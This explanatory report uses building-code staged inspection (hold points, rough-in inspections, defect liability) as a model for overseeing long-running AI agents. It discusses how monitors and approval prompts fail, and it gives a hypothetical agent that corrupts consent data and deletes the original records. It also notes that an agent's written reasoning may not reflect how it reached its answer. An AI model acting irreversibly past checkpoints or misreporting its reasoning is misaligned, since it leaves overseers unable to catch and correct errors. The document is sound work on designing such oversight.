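# Staged inspection as a model for overseeing AI agents: checking work before it is hidden or irreversible

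## What is staged inspection, and how could it apply to AI agents?

Staged inspection means checking work at set points during a job, before the next stage covers it or builds on it. Local building departments oversee house construction this way. For example, an inspector visits during the rough-in, the stage when the pipes, ducts and wires are in place but the walls are still open, and looks at the joints, the cables and the holes in the framing. If the work passes, a crew covers it with drywall and paints.

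An inspector can check the pipes in an open wall in minutes. Once the drywall is up, someone has to cut it out for the inspection and then hang, tape and paint new board, even if the pipes are fine. In Maryland, St. Mary's County's *International Residential Code 2018 Section R109 Inspections* (2023) therefore requires the permit applicant to keep work exposed until an inspector approves it, and exempts the county from paying to remove whatever covers it.

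The open wall is a hold point, which means work may not continue until an inspector has approved it. At a witness point, the builder must notify the inspector, who may attend, but work may continue if the inspector does not come.

### AI agents and long tasks

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. A coding agent, for example, can look through a project's files, edit several of them, run tests and revise its own work while the user does something else (Shi and DiFranzo, *When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,436 agent tools and sorted them by their effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Two thirds of the tools were for software development.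 Most action tools did medium-stakes work like file editing, though some handled financial transactions.

A long-horizon task takes an agent many dependent steps, often over hours or days, and the dependence matters more than the duration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an organisation that tests AI systems, counts a job as one long task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By that standard, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A checker can sample the thousand mathematics answers at the end because an error in one doesn't affect the others, but a wrong assumption early in the debugging can affect everything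 after it.

METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. In May 2026, when it added results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Each run leaves a trajectory, a full record of the agent's actions, their results and its written reasoning. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count one round of reasoning plus one action as a step. They define the "decisive error" as the error that, in hindsight, determined that a run would fail. They found that errors often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. Lock-in is the step after which nobody saw a failing run recover, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.

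### A customer database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move two million customer records from an old database to a new one with a different layout. Over a day, the agent reads the old tables, writes a conversion script, runs it, repairs the records that the new database rejects, connects the company's website to the new database, and deletes the old copy to save storage.

Suppose the old database had a field for marketing consent that could be "yes", "no" or blank. The new database accepts only "yes" or "no", and the agent's script turned every blank into "yes". The new database accepts the records, the website works and the tests pass.

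Just before the deletion, a reviewer (the person or AI model that examines the work at a stop) could draw 50 records at random and compare the old and new versions. If one customer in ten had left the field blank, the sample would contain at least one altered record with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent. The reviewer might still miss the error. The detection rate is the share of errors present at a check that the check finds. If the reviewer did notice the error, it could be fixed by correcting the script and running it again, because the old records would still exist.

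After the deletion, no one can tell a real "yes" from an invented one because there is nothing left to compare them with. The company has a latent defect, a fault that reasonable inspection of the finished work would not reveal, and will probably learn of it from angry customers. If a backup were stored elsewhere, the company could perform a rollback, restoring the system to an earlier saved state, but someone would still have to recover every order and address change that came in after the switch.

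### Hidden work and irreversible work

A check can come too late because the work is already hidden, meaning it has become hard to examine, or irreversible, meaning it has become hard to undo. A closing step is one that makes earlier work hidden or irreversible. Both effects are matters of degree. For example, a worker can remove drywall in an afternoon, but removing a concrete foundation takes much longer.

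| | Cheap to undo | Expensive to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to examine** | Building: pipes and wires in an open wall. Agent: a short draft of the conversion script that has not yet run. | Building: a concrete footing in the wrong place, which a tape measure shows but only a jackhammer removes. Agent: a mistaken email to every customer. |
| **Expensive to examine** | Building: a circuit breaker in a sealed case, which an electrician cannot see into but can swap in minutes. Agent: a 40,000-line change to a program whose previous version is still on file. | Building: misplaced steel inside a poured foundation. Agent: the converted customer records after the old copy is gone. |

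In a building, work usually becomes hidden and hard to reverse at the same time, because the material that covers it also blocks repairs. In software, either can happen without the other. For example, a change too large for anyone to read can still be undone with one command, because copies are easy to keep, while an email can't be unsent even if anyone could read it in ten seconds.

Errors in an agent's work can stay hidden even though the agent, unlike a building crew, leaves a record of every step, because reading that record takes a lot of effort. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a user often receives a concise result after many steps, and that this summary can conceal where the decisive action happened. The agent's written reasoning is not a dependable guide either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026)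 cites research by Anthropic suggesting that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

An inspector who finds an error after an irreversible step can't undo it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for approval after it has already acted. Shi and DiFranzo similarly say that a checkpoint that appears after a payment or a change to a record captures consent too late.

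### Other ways to check

An inspector could also stand beside the electrician all day and approve each step. Similarly, an agent can ask for permission before each action that might matter, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists as one of three common patterns. This catches a bad action before it takes effect, if the person reads the request. But Casper and colleagues consider it impossible for humans to approve each action as chains of actions grow. They also report that Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, meaning that people get used to the prompts and start approving without looking.

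Checking only the end result takes much less work than staged inspection, and it leaves the agent free to choose its own method. It is enough for many jobs. Koenig and Moo (2003), two programmers who watched builders add a second floor to their house, wondered in *Notes from the Construction Zone* whether construction needs inspectors only because a house is so much harder to correct afterwards than a program. That is a serious reason to doubt that a program with good tests and saved versions needs staged inspection. It does not apply to the customer database, because the final tests pass and by then there is no way to correct a mistake.

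A person can also watch the agent continuously. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, has a "watch mode" that requires a person to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email. A watcher can catch an error at any point, including where nobody thought to schedule a stop. Casper and colleagues also cite Anthropic's data on its own users, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often, so some people seem to move from approving towards watching. The watcher has to stay attentive for the whole run and react before the next step, even though the agent works faster than they do. An AI monitor can check every step of a long run, but if it can only raise an alert, it will report the deletion of the old database after it has happened.

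Staged inspection stops the agent at a few points, just before work becomes hidden or irreversible, and lets it work uninterrupted in between. Unlike an ordinary confirmation prompt, each stop has the reviewer check the whole stage. In the database example, a confirmation prompt would have the agent request permission to delete the old copy. A reviewer who judged only that command would have every reason to approve it, since it is correct and part of the plan, but would miss the error made hours earlier in the script.

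Existing guidance on AI agents comes close to staged inspection. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, wants organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. Casper and colleagues list its four triggers as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user sets. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. *Externalization in LLM Agents* names sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as signals for calling a human. All three lists include irreversibility, but none includes a step whose only effect is to make earlier work hard to examine. For a building inspector, such a step is reason enough to stop the job, and this trigger is the main thing the building model would add.

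Staged inspection would also have drawbacks. Each stop takes time even when nothing is wrong, and a reviewer can raise a false alarm by halting or correcting work that was sound.

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes a laboratory system that already works much like this. It automates measurements by secondary ion mass spectrometry, which identifies what a material contains by knocking charged particles off its surface. A fixed control program runs the measurements and pauses at checkpoints defined in an approved plan. At each checkpoint, an AI agent compares the results with the plan's quality criteria and records one of four decisions: accept, adjust a setting, retry within limits, or hold everything until a person responds. Because the agent inspects the work rather than producing it, the system demonstrates inspection at planned stages but doesn't test whether anyone can inspect an agent's own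 long and messy work.

Outside such cases, public documents reveal little about where the checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources on agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, and the placement of checkpoints in 6. These counts measure only what was disclosed, because they chose sources rich in technical detail and companies may have controls that they do not publish.

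### Where the comparison comes from

Programmers were comparing their work with building inspection well before there were AI agents to oversee. Koenig and Moo often had to arrange for an inspector before their builders could proceed, and they thought it unusual in software for anyone to have the power to demand rework. A 2010 blog post, *A Software Lesson from the County Building Inspector*, proposed specific stages for inspecting software. Its author was having a deck built, and the county had inspected the plans, the post holes and the frame before any decking went down. The post suggested similar inspections of a software project's plan, its "footers" (basics such as version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code), its "framing" (the underlying framework) and the finished product. Commenters replied that programmers already did this and called it code review. The author answered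 that a review by a teammate is like a foreman checking the crew, whereas a county inspector comes from outside and can halt the job.

The best-known version of the comparison proposes standards for what software must contain, rather than staged inspection. Carl Landwehr, who led cybersecurity research at the US Naval Research Laboratory for 23 years, presented it in a December 2013 keynote, *A Building Code for Building Code*. The standards were meant to keep software free of the most common security flaws. His slides from May of that year, *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*, list "inspection during construction" among the features of real building codes, but the proposal favours examining the delivered software over examining the development process. The draft code for medical devices in his *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (2015) takes the same approach.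 It specifies the properties of the "bricks", such as a programming language that rules out certain memory errors, and contains no schedule of inspections.

In the Communications of the ACM column *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, Landwehr warns against any requirement that only intensive expert review could satisfy, because qualified reviewers would become a bottleneck. This is a reason to avoid relying on human inspectors where possible, and it is a stronger reason when agents must wait for people to inspect their work.

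Koenig and Moo had raised another difficulty. A building code records a consensus among engineers about how to build, but they saw no equally strong consensus about how to write programs. An inspector can check an open wall against the building code, but the reviewer of a half-finished database conversion has no equivalent standard and would need criteria written for that particular job, like those the laboratory plan in *PACE-SIMS* sets for its measurements.

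## How do building rules keep work open until it is inspected?

In most of the United States, an inspector checks an open wall against a local version of the International Residential Code (IRC), a model code that the International Code Council publishes and states and cities adopt, often with changes. Section R109 lists the inspections of a house and the rules that make a builder wait for them. The City of Groton's *2015 IRC Portion of the 2018 Connecticut State Building Code* gives the full section, with Connecticut's additions marked.

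### From the footing to the final inspection

Footings are the strips of concrete on which a house stands. The inspector comes after the trenches are dug and the steel reinforcing bars are in place, but before the concrete is poured. St. Mary's County has its inspectors verify the footing's depth and width, the steel, how much weight the soil can bear, and the footing's location on the lot. Shums Coda Associates' *Combination Inspections of IRC Buildings* (2024), a set of training slides for inspectors, calls for at least three inches of concrete between the steel and the earth, and for ties or supports that keep the bars from shifting during the pour. The inspector can check the spacing with a tape measure only until the concrete covers the steel.

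R109 covers the footings and foundation walls in one foundation inspection. St. Mary's County inspects the walls separately, when their forms and steel are standing, to check their height, thickness and openings. Its inspectors return before the builder pushes soil back against the finished walls, because the soil will bury the drains and waterproofing. They also check a basement floor before concrete covers the pipes beneath it.

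An inspector can't tell whether a pipe leaks by looking at it, so the plumber has to test it. For underground drains, Shums Coda Associates describe a test in which a ten-foot column of water must hold for 15 minutes. The water puts about 4.3 pounds per square inch on the lowest joints, and if one leaks, the water level drops. The plumber can instead use air at 5 pounds per square inch, except in PVC or ABS plastic pipe.

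Once the frame and roof are up, plumbers, electricians and heating installers put in pipes, wires and ducts. Under R109, the rough inspection happens before anyone covers this work and before fixtures or appliances go in. The inspector checks the size, material and support of the pipes, the duct seals, the wire thickness and the tightness of the electrical connections. If the code requires the pipes to be tested, inspectors in Bellevue, Washington, look at them during the test.

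The framing inspection comes after the rough inspection, even though the carpenters worked first, because plumbers and electricians drill and cut through the frame. If the inspector approved the joists before the plumber arrived, the plumber could then change what had been approved. Shums Coda Associates' *Residential Building Inspections* (2024) gives the limits for these cuts. A hole in a solid wooden floor joist must be narrower than a third of the joist's depth and at least two inches from its top and bottom edges. A common joist is 9¼ inches deep, so the largest hole is about three inches across. In a load-bearing wall, a notch may take up to a quarter of a stud's width.

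Some cities also require a check before the plumber starts. A December 2023 ordinance in Topeka, Kansas, forbids rough-in work until an official has approved the wall bracing, which keeps the house from leaning in the wind. It also requires the framing inspection to come before the insulation inspection.

Drywall hides the work behind it, but in a wall that must resist fire, such as one between two attached homes, the drywall itself also needs an inspection. R109 requires this inspection after the boards are up and before anyone tapes the joints and covers the fasteners.

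The final inspection takes place after all the permitted work is done and before anyone moves in. The inspector runs the hot water, adjusts the thermostat and checks that the exhaust fans work. Most of the pipes, wires and steel are hidden by then, so the final inspection relies on the earlier ones. According to the training slides, inspectors should check the record card on site to confirm that every earlier inspection took place.

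Some places split the job into more inspections than others. In Texas, the City of Kingsville's *Inspections required* (2021) lists six inspections for plumbing alone. North Carolina has eight for the whole building, according to the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal's *2018 NC Administrative Code and Policies (NCACP), Section 107 Inspections* (2026), and state law restricts local governments from adding other routine ones.

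### What makes the builder wait

The permit holder must tell the building official when work is ready and must provide access to it (R109.3). Under R109.4, no one may work past any inspection point without the official's approval. The official either approves the finished portion or tells the permit holder what fails. The builder must correct any failed work and may not cover it until the official agrees.

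The City of Bellevue enforces its inspections by controlling utility connections. A builder can't connect rough-in work to the main utilities until it passes inspection, or connect a regulated electrical system to its power source without authorisation. A builder who carries on without passing inspection can therefore end up with a house that has no power. The city may also charge for a visit if the work isn't ready, the builder hasn't made earlier corrections, the approved plans are missing or the inspector can't get in.

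An inspection stop can apply to only part of the work on a site. In North Carolina, Sampson County's *Required Building Inspections* requires builders to leave certain lintels (the beams over openings) uncovered until approval if they must be bolted to the frame. Work may continue where a lintel rests on masonry or concrete without bolts.

Building rules also make exceptions for work that someone can check in another way. Connecticut lets a builder bury a heat pump's pipe loop before inspection if the loop has already passed a test. The state's mechanical rules also let replacement heating equipment run before inspection in occupied buildings outside the residential code. The owner must request an inspection within 48 hours of finishing the work and before any permanent part of the building conceals the equipment. This lets people use the equipment before it is inspected but not hide it,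 which makes sense when the building would otherwise go without heat.

Approval doesn't transfer responsibility to the inspector. St. Mary's County and the cities of Bellevue and Topeka all provide that passing an inspection doesn't make a violation legal. The North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal explains that officials are not on site all the time and only spot-check the many similar items in a building. Some items, such as the nails in the roof sheathing, may not be visible at the framing inspection, and the permit holder remains responsible for them. State law does give the builder some protection when an inspector returns to check a correction and notices a new problem in something the department had already approved. That problem can't delay a temporary certificate of occupancy.

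### When the inspector does not come

A rule that makes the builder wait for an inspection also lets a slow inspector delay the job. R109, as the City of Groton prints it, sets no deadline for the inspector's visit. In North Carolina, the permit holder can ask the State Fire Marshal to send someone else if the local department hasn't inspected within two business days of the first request, or says that it won't.

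One trade's finished work may also have to wait for the other trades before it is inspected. In March 2026, North Carolina's home builders' association asked whether a local department could refuse to inspect finished work, such as plumbing, until the other trades were ready. The Office of State Fire Marshal answered in April that it could. Departments may do partial inspections, but the code only requires the eight on the list.

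Construction contracts deal with a late inspector differently. FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large projects. Clause 7.3 of its 2017 construction contract requires the contractor to notify the engineer before covering work. The client's staff must then inspect without unreasonable delay, or the engineer must say that no inspection is needed. If nobody replies or comes at the appointed time, the contractor may cover the work.

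Article 798 of China's Civil Code also requires the contractor to notify the client before concealing work. If the client doesn't inspect in time, the contractor may extend the completion date and claim compensation for losses such as idle labour. The article doesn't itself give the contractor permission to cover the work.

FIDIC's rule protects the schedule, and the Chinese rule protects the inspection by charging the delay to the party who caused it. For an agent, the choice between these rules determines what happens when a request for review times out. In the customer database example, FIDIC's rule would let the agent delete the old records if the reviewer was asleep and didn't respond. Waiting until morning would mean storing the records for one more night. If the agent were waiting to repair a website that was losing orders, the delay could do more harm than the missed check.

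### Who pays to reopen the work

Bellevue, Topeka and St. Mary's County never pay to open covered work or put it back, even if the work is sound. Section R109.1 of the Connecticut text does not include this exemption from payment.

FIDIC's clause 7.3 also puts the cost on a contractor who covered work without giving notice. The American Institute of Architects' standard contract conditions, A201, divide the cost according to fault. Under section 12.1 of the 2017 edition, a contractor who covered work against the architect's request or the contract's specific requirements pays to uncover and replace it, whatever the architect finds. If the architect had not asked to see the work before it was covered, the contractor must still uncover it on request, but pays only if it doesn't comply with the contract. Otherwise, the owner pays.

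Under A201, the owner's side pays if a wall is opened at the architect's demand and the work proves sound, so the architect has a reason not to demand this on a hunch. The city codes don't charge the inspector's side for such false alarms. They give the builder a stronger reason to wait for inspection, but their cost rule doesn't discourage inspectors from asking to see too much.

### Hold points and witness points

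R109 can use one list for every house because houses go up in much the same order. Larger projects often have an inspection and test plan written for the particular job. It lists the steps, what counts as acceptable at each one, and who checks it. A plan for a reinforced concrete wall might include these entries:

| Step | What counts as acceptable | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arrives on site | The supplier's certificate matches the grade on the drawing | The inspector reads the certificate |
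| Crew fixes the steel inside the forms | Spacing and concrete cover match the drawing | Hold point |
| Crew pours the concrete | A sample of wet concrete passes a stiffness test | Witness point |
| Crew removes the forms | Any cracks or gaps are within the agreed limit | Hold point |

Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, from an Australian builder's quality manual, allows parties such as a client's representative, a consultant or a public authority to release a hold point. FIDIC's rule for covering work resembles a witness point, because the contractor may continue if nobody comes to inspect, while R109.4 creates a hold point.

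If a US nuclear project needs mandatory hold points, the law requires the relevant documents to identify each one. Work may not continue past a hold point without the consent of a representative designated by the plant's owner or licence applicant. The representative may inspect the work or witness it, and the work must stop in either case. This rule is Criterion X of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which covers the quality of nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces it, along with a similar rule for storing spent nuclear fuel, 10 CFR 72.160.

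Criterion X calls for examinations or tests at each work operation "where necessary to assure quality", so someone has to decide where the hold points go. A company using AI agents is in a situation closer to this than to R109, because tasks such as a database conversion and a research project have no common sequence of stages.

Other parts of Appendix B make the stops usable. Criterion V requires job instructions to include numerical or descriptive acceptance criteria. Criterion XIV requires stamps, tags or similar marks that show which items have passed, so that nobody bypasses an inspection by accident. Criterion XVII requires inspection records to identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and what was done about any deficiency.

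The current version of these requirements may become optional. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants choose a different, "internationally aligned" quality assurance framework, as part of a larger effort to make reactor licensing faster and more flexible.

### Who may inspect

The blogger who compared software with deck-building thought a teammate's review was no substitute for an outside inspection by the county. Other safety rules allow inspectors from the same company but restrict what they do and who can overrule them.

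eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, subpart L of 14 CFR Part 121, requires each US airline to list the maintenance work that needs a separate inspection. The list must include any work that could endanger the flight if a mechanic did it badly or used the wrong part. Under section 121.371(c), nobody may perform a required inspection of their own work. The inspector must also have the right training and certificate, appear on a list of authorised people, and work under an inspection unit during the check.

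The inspection unit and the maintenance staff must be separate up to the level of the manager responsible for both. Only that manager or the inspection unit's own supervisors may overturn an inspector's decision, so a maintenance supervisor who needs the aircraft back by evening can't. Nuclear projects have a comparable rule. Criterion I, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, requires that people who check quality have enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

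The airline rules also guard against one person making the same mistake twice. Some two-engine aircraft fly routes far from any airport, where losing both engines would be disastrous. For these aircraft, Section 121.374 generally forbids an airline to work on two copies of the same critical system during one maintenance visit if bad work could make the system fail. If the airline can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each copy, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one who does both. Someone must then test the result. Two AI agents built on the same model could pose a similar problem because they may have the same weaknesses.

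Building departments also rely on outsiders to inspect some work. St. Mary's County accepts reports from licensed engineers on footings, foundations and other early work, and from certain qualified tradespeople on plumbing, gas and heating. Under the City of Austin's *Building Foundation Inspection Checklist*, city inspectors don't inspect foundations for new construction, additions or remodels. Instead, the builder supplies a report by a registered design professional and presents a copy at the final inspection. By then the foundation has long been under the house, so the city depends almost entirely on the professional's honesty and skill.

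North Carolina inspectors may not demand an affidavit that a house complies with the residential code instead of inspecting the house themselves.

### When no later check can verify the work

Some work can't be fully checked even while it is open. A weld can look smooth even though the metal underneath hasn't fused. X-rays and ultrasound reveal many flaws, but measuring a weld's strength directly requires pulling or bending it until it breaks.

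Engineers call this kind of work a special process, and they do much of the checking before the job starts. A company first writes a welding procedure that specifies conditions such as the metal, filler, electric current and temperature. A welder follows it on a test piece, which a laboratory cuts up and bends or pulls apart. If the piece is strong enough, the company may use the procedure within the tested limits. Each welder must also pass a test before working on the real structure. Criterion IX of Appendix B requires qualified people and procedures for welding, heat treatment and nondestructive testing.

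Nondestructive testing, such as ultrasound, belongs on the list even though it is itself a way to inspect welds. A technician who misses a crack can produce the same clean report as one who examined a sound weld, so the project has to test the inspector's method too.

Criterion X requires the project to monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce a product if inspecting the product itself is impossible or "disadvantageous". If neither inspection nor monitoring gives enough control alone, it requires both.

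For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a trial on similar jobs whose correct results are already known. A company could test the agent on a thousand old customer records that experts had converted by hand, and then allow it to work only with the same model, instructions and tools. A new model version would need a new trial, just as a new filler metal may need a new test piece. But a successful trial would be weaker evidence about the next job than a weld test is, because a weld on a test plate closely resembles a weld on a pipe, while two database conversions can differ in the field that causes trouble.

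### What an agent scheme would have to copy

The first requirement is a written standard, which can apply to a single job, as under Appendix B. In the database example, someone could specify before the run that a blank marketing consent must never become a "yes". This works only if that person thinks of blank fields. A more general criterion, such as requiring every sampled record to keep its original meaning, would cover more errors but leave more to the reviewer's judgement.

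The scheme also needs a way to notify the reviewer. A builder knows when the drywall is going up, but an agent may treat deleting the old database as routine cleaning. It would be safer for the surrounding software to recognise certain commands and notify the reviewer automatically. The scheme should also require access as well as notice, as R109.3 does for builders. The reviewer needs the old tables, the new tables and the script, not just the agent's summary.

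The company could make the stop binding by withholding the agent's permission to delete the old database until the reviewer approves, much as Bellevue withholds electricity. An instruction to wait would be weaker because it works only if the agent follows it.

The inspector must be someone other than the agent that did the work, and a project manager with a deadline must not be able to overrule the inspector. Whether a second AI model is independent enough to inspect the work depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

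The agent's trajectory records only the work, so a separate record should identify the reviewer, what they examined, what they found and which version they approved. Gromicko and Gromicko, in *From Foundation to Roof*, write that building inspectors usually give their result by phone, email or a note on site, while Connecticut requires it in writing. For software, the version matters as much as the result, because the reviewer has to look again if the agent changes the script after approval, just as a building inspector checks the joists after the plumber has drilled them.

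Finally, the rules have to say who pays. A builder who covers a pipe too early loses money, but an agent has no money to lose, so the cost has to fall on people who can change how the agent works, such as the team that deployed it. If that team must pay to reconstruct anything its agent hid or deleted without approval, it has a reason to make the agent stop and wait for approval. If the reviewers' department must pay when it reopens approved work and finds nothing wrong, as the owner does under A201, it has a reason to be selective about what it reopens, though it may also become too reluctant to reopen work.

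## What do hidden defects cost when they are found late?

If nobody finds a bad pipe joint behind a wall while the builder is still on site, it passes to the owner with the house. The defect may take years to show. By then the builder has collected the final payment and the crew has moved on, so the law has to set how long the owner can still make the builder pay.

### Patent and latent defects in law

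California law gives owners longer to sue over latent defects, such as a gap in the waterproofing under a tiled balcony, than over patent defects, which a reasonable inspection would reveal, such as a missing handrail. An owner can't sue over a patent defect more than four years after "substantial completion" of the work, under *Section 337.1* (2020) of the California Code of Civil Procedure. For a latent defect, *Section 337.15* (2026) sets the limit at ten years.

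According to the Supreme Court of California's *Lantzy v. Centex Homes*, the owner of a building with a latent defect must also sue within three or four years of when they discovered the defect or should have discovered it. This limitation period is separate from the ten-year period of repose, which starts at completion and runs out whether or not anyone has found the defect.

Starting the limitation period at discovery protects owners, who could not have acted sooner. Repose sets a final deadline regardless of discovery, which protects builders, designers and their insurers from claims that might be made thirty years later, when the drawings are gone and nobody remembers the job. An owner who finds a defect in the eleventh year generally has no claim, however well hidden it was.

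An earlier case before the Supreme Court of California, *Regents v. Hartford*, shows how the two periods interact. The University of California discovered dry rot in a project's balconies about nine and a half years after completion. Under the ten-year rule, an owner in that position has about six months left to sue, rather than three or four years. The parties also disputed whether a reasonable inspection would have revealed the problem sooner, so a trial may have to decide whether a defect was latent.

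### What construction defects cost

Published estimates of the cost of rework, meaning redoing faulty work, run from less than 1 percent to 20 percent of a project's value. *The Costs of Rework* (Love, Smith and colleagues, 2018) attributes much of this spread to differing definitions. The high figures often include design changes, such as a client moving a doorway after the wall is up, while the low ones count only work that a contractor got wrong and had to correct.

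Love and colleagues used the narrower definition, counting only the direct cost to the contractor. They studied one Australian contractor's records of 19,605 rework events on 346 projects between 2009 and 2015. In the 98 projects with complete cost data, rework cost an average of 0.39 percent of the original contract value, and the median was 0.05 percent. Even so, rework reduced the contractor's average yearly profit by 28 percent.

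Just 88 events, or 0.45 percent of them, accounted for 34 percent of the total cost. On one road project, collapsed, blocked or missing drains cost AU$500,000, which the contractor blamed on inadequate supervision. On the same project, sagging supports for a bridge deck cost AU$999,000 even though the sag appeared before the crew poured the concrete, so finding a fault before it is covered doesn't guarantee a cheap repair.

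There is less evidence about faults that surface after completion. ASCE's *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026) summarises a newer study by Peter Love, in which a contractor's rework before completion averaged 0.38 percent of contract value. The contractor had no data on later repairs, but its quality managers suggested that these cost about as much again, so half of the study's total of 0.76 percent is their estimate. The study also found that the contractor had underreported its rework by 300 percent.

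Some definitions of a defect can also leave the errors that inspections catch out of the statistics. The UK's Get It Right Initiative (GIRI) counts an error as a defect only if it remains after the work is handed over to the next contractor or the client. If an inspector finds a bad joint and the plumber fixes it before handover, it isn't counted as a defect.

### How long construction defects stay hidden

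Some of the best recent figures on defects in finished buildings come from Building Commission NSW's *2025 Strata Defects Survey* (2026). Apartment managers in New South Wales, Australia, reported on 520 buildings, 53 percent of which had at least one serious defect. The survey covered only buildings of at least four storeys that joined the state's register between July 2018 and June 2024. The response rate was 42 percent, and managers with defects to report may have been more likely to respond.

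Older buildings had far more known defects. Inside Strata's *Building Defects in Strata*, a summary from the managers' trade association, reports that managers knew of waterproofing defects in 66 percent of the buildings registered in 2018 but only 7 percent of those registered in 2024. The state reformed its building laws in between, so the newer buildings may be better. But a 2024 building was only about a year old at the time of the survey, and serious defects often take several years to appear, a delay the survey report calls "detection lag".

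Waterproofing defects fell from 52 percent in buildings from 2018–2021 to 22 percent in those from 2022–2024, while problems with key services barely changed (15 and 14 percent). Residents use a building's services every day and probably notice quickly when they fail, but water can seep into a wall unnoticed for years. The pattern fits detection lag, though it would also fit reforms that improved waterproofing more than services. Surveying the 2024 buildings again in 2031 would help distinguish the two explanations.

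*Analyzing construction defects*, by the actuarial firm Milliman, reports that insurance claims are usually made several years after a home is completed, and often as many as ten. Claims are a poor guide to defects that appear later, because the right to claim often ends at about ten years.

France has the same cut-off. *Observatoire de la Qualité de la Construction* (2026), from the French construction quality agency AQC, analyses defects that owners report under ten-year building cover. Water leaks made up 67 percent of them in 2023–2025. The data exclude repairs that cost less than €1,915 or more than €162,000 (the 2025 limits), so the most expensive repairs are missing. Insurers' payments under the policies that fund these repairs rose from €729 million in 2015 to €1,291 million in 2024, an average of 6.6 percent a year. However, higher repair prices would raise that total even if builders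 made no more mistakes.

One French trend supports early checks. Shallow foundations accounted for 6.2 percent of defects in houses in 1996–2005 and 1.4 percent in 2023–2025. AQC's experts link the fall to soil studies, which the law now requires before construction. The studies have led builders to dig deeper, which costs little before anyone pours the concrete. But these figures are shares of all defects, so part of the fall could come from increases in other defects, such as badly installed showers.

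None of these figures compares the cost of a late repair with the cost of the same repair made before the builder covered the work. Apartment owners in New South Wales spent an average of A$215,400 per building on serious defects, according to Inside Strata, but some of that work would have been expensive at any stage.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

Software researchers have tried to measure the effect of finding defects late directly. One of their starting points was a form of staged inspection at IBM, which *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes. Each stage of programming had exit criteria that the work had to meet before it counted as complete. A team inspected the detailed design before anyone wrote the code, and inspected the code before anyone tested it. In one trial, a further inspection followed the unit tests, which check small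 pieces of a program separately.

A typical team had four members: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each member studied the material alone. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, explained the design and covered every branch of its logic. The others looked for errors but didn't discuss how to fix them. Meetings lasted no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that. The moderator then checked every correction. If more than 5 percent of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

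In a trial on part of a large operating system, coding productivity rose by 23 percent, even after Fagan counted the time spent on inspections. Per thousand lines of code, the design inspection saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time and the code inspection saved 51. The inspection after the unit tests took 20 hours more than it saved.

Fagan also reported on a business program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 82 percent of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use, and unit tests found the rest. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, instead of the 62 that the company's estimating software had predicted. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single program, and no second team did the same job without inspections. The 82 percent is also not a true detection rate, because it leaves out errors that nobody found. Fagan warned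 that the results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

### Does an error cost 100 times more to fix later?

Fagan wrote that correcting errors early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than correcting them in the last half of the process. The software engineer Barry Boehm made this idea famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His curve for the cost of fixing an error rises about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, but is much flatter for small ones. The intuition is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of wrong lines of code, along with tests and manuals that match them.

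In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked at citations for the claim that defects are harder to fix the later they are found, and traced nearly all of them to Boehm's book or his related work. The book's data came from four companies in the 1970s, and its source for IBM was Fagan's article. The original data points were never published, and in some of the sources it was unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. A later paper listed nine studies supporting the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

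Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded the phases in which each error was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of errors it removed, so their figures include the time spent finding errors as well as fixing them.

| Where the error began | Median minutes, first review | Median minutes, system test | 90th percentile, first review | 90th percentile, system test |
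|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements (what the program must do) | 13 | 24 | 42 | 126 |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 37 | 40 |
| Code | 10 | 13 | 35 | 47 |

The largest increase in the table is threefold, for the slowest requirements errors. Almost none of the differences between phases were statistically significant. The exception was errors from the planning phase, which took a median of 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit tests.

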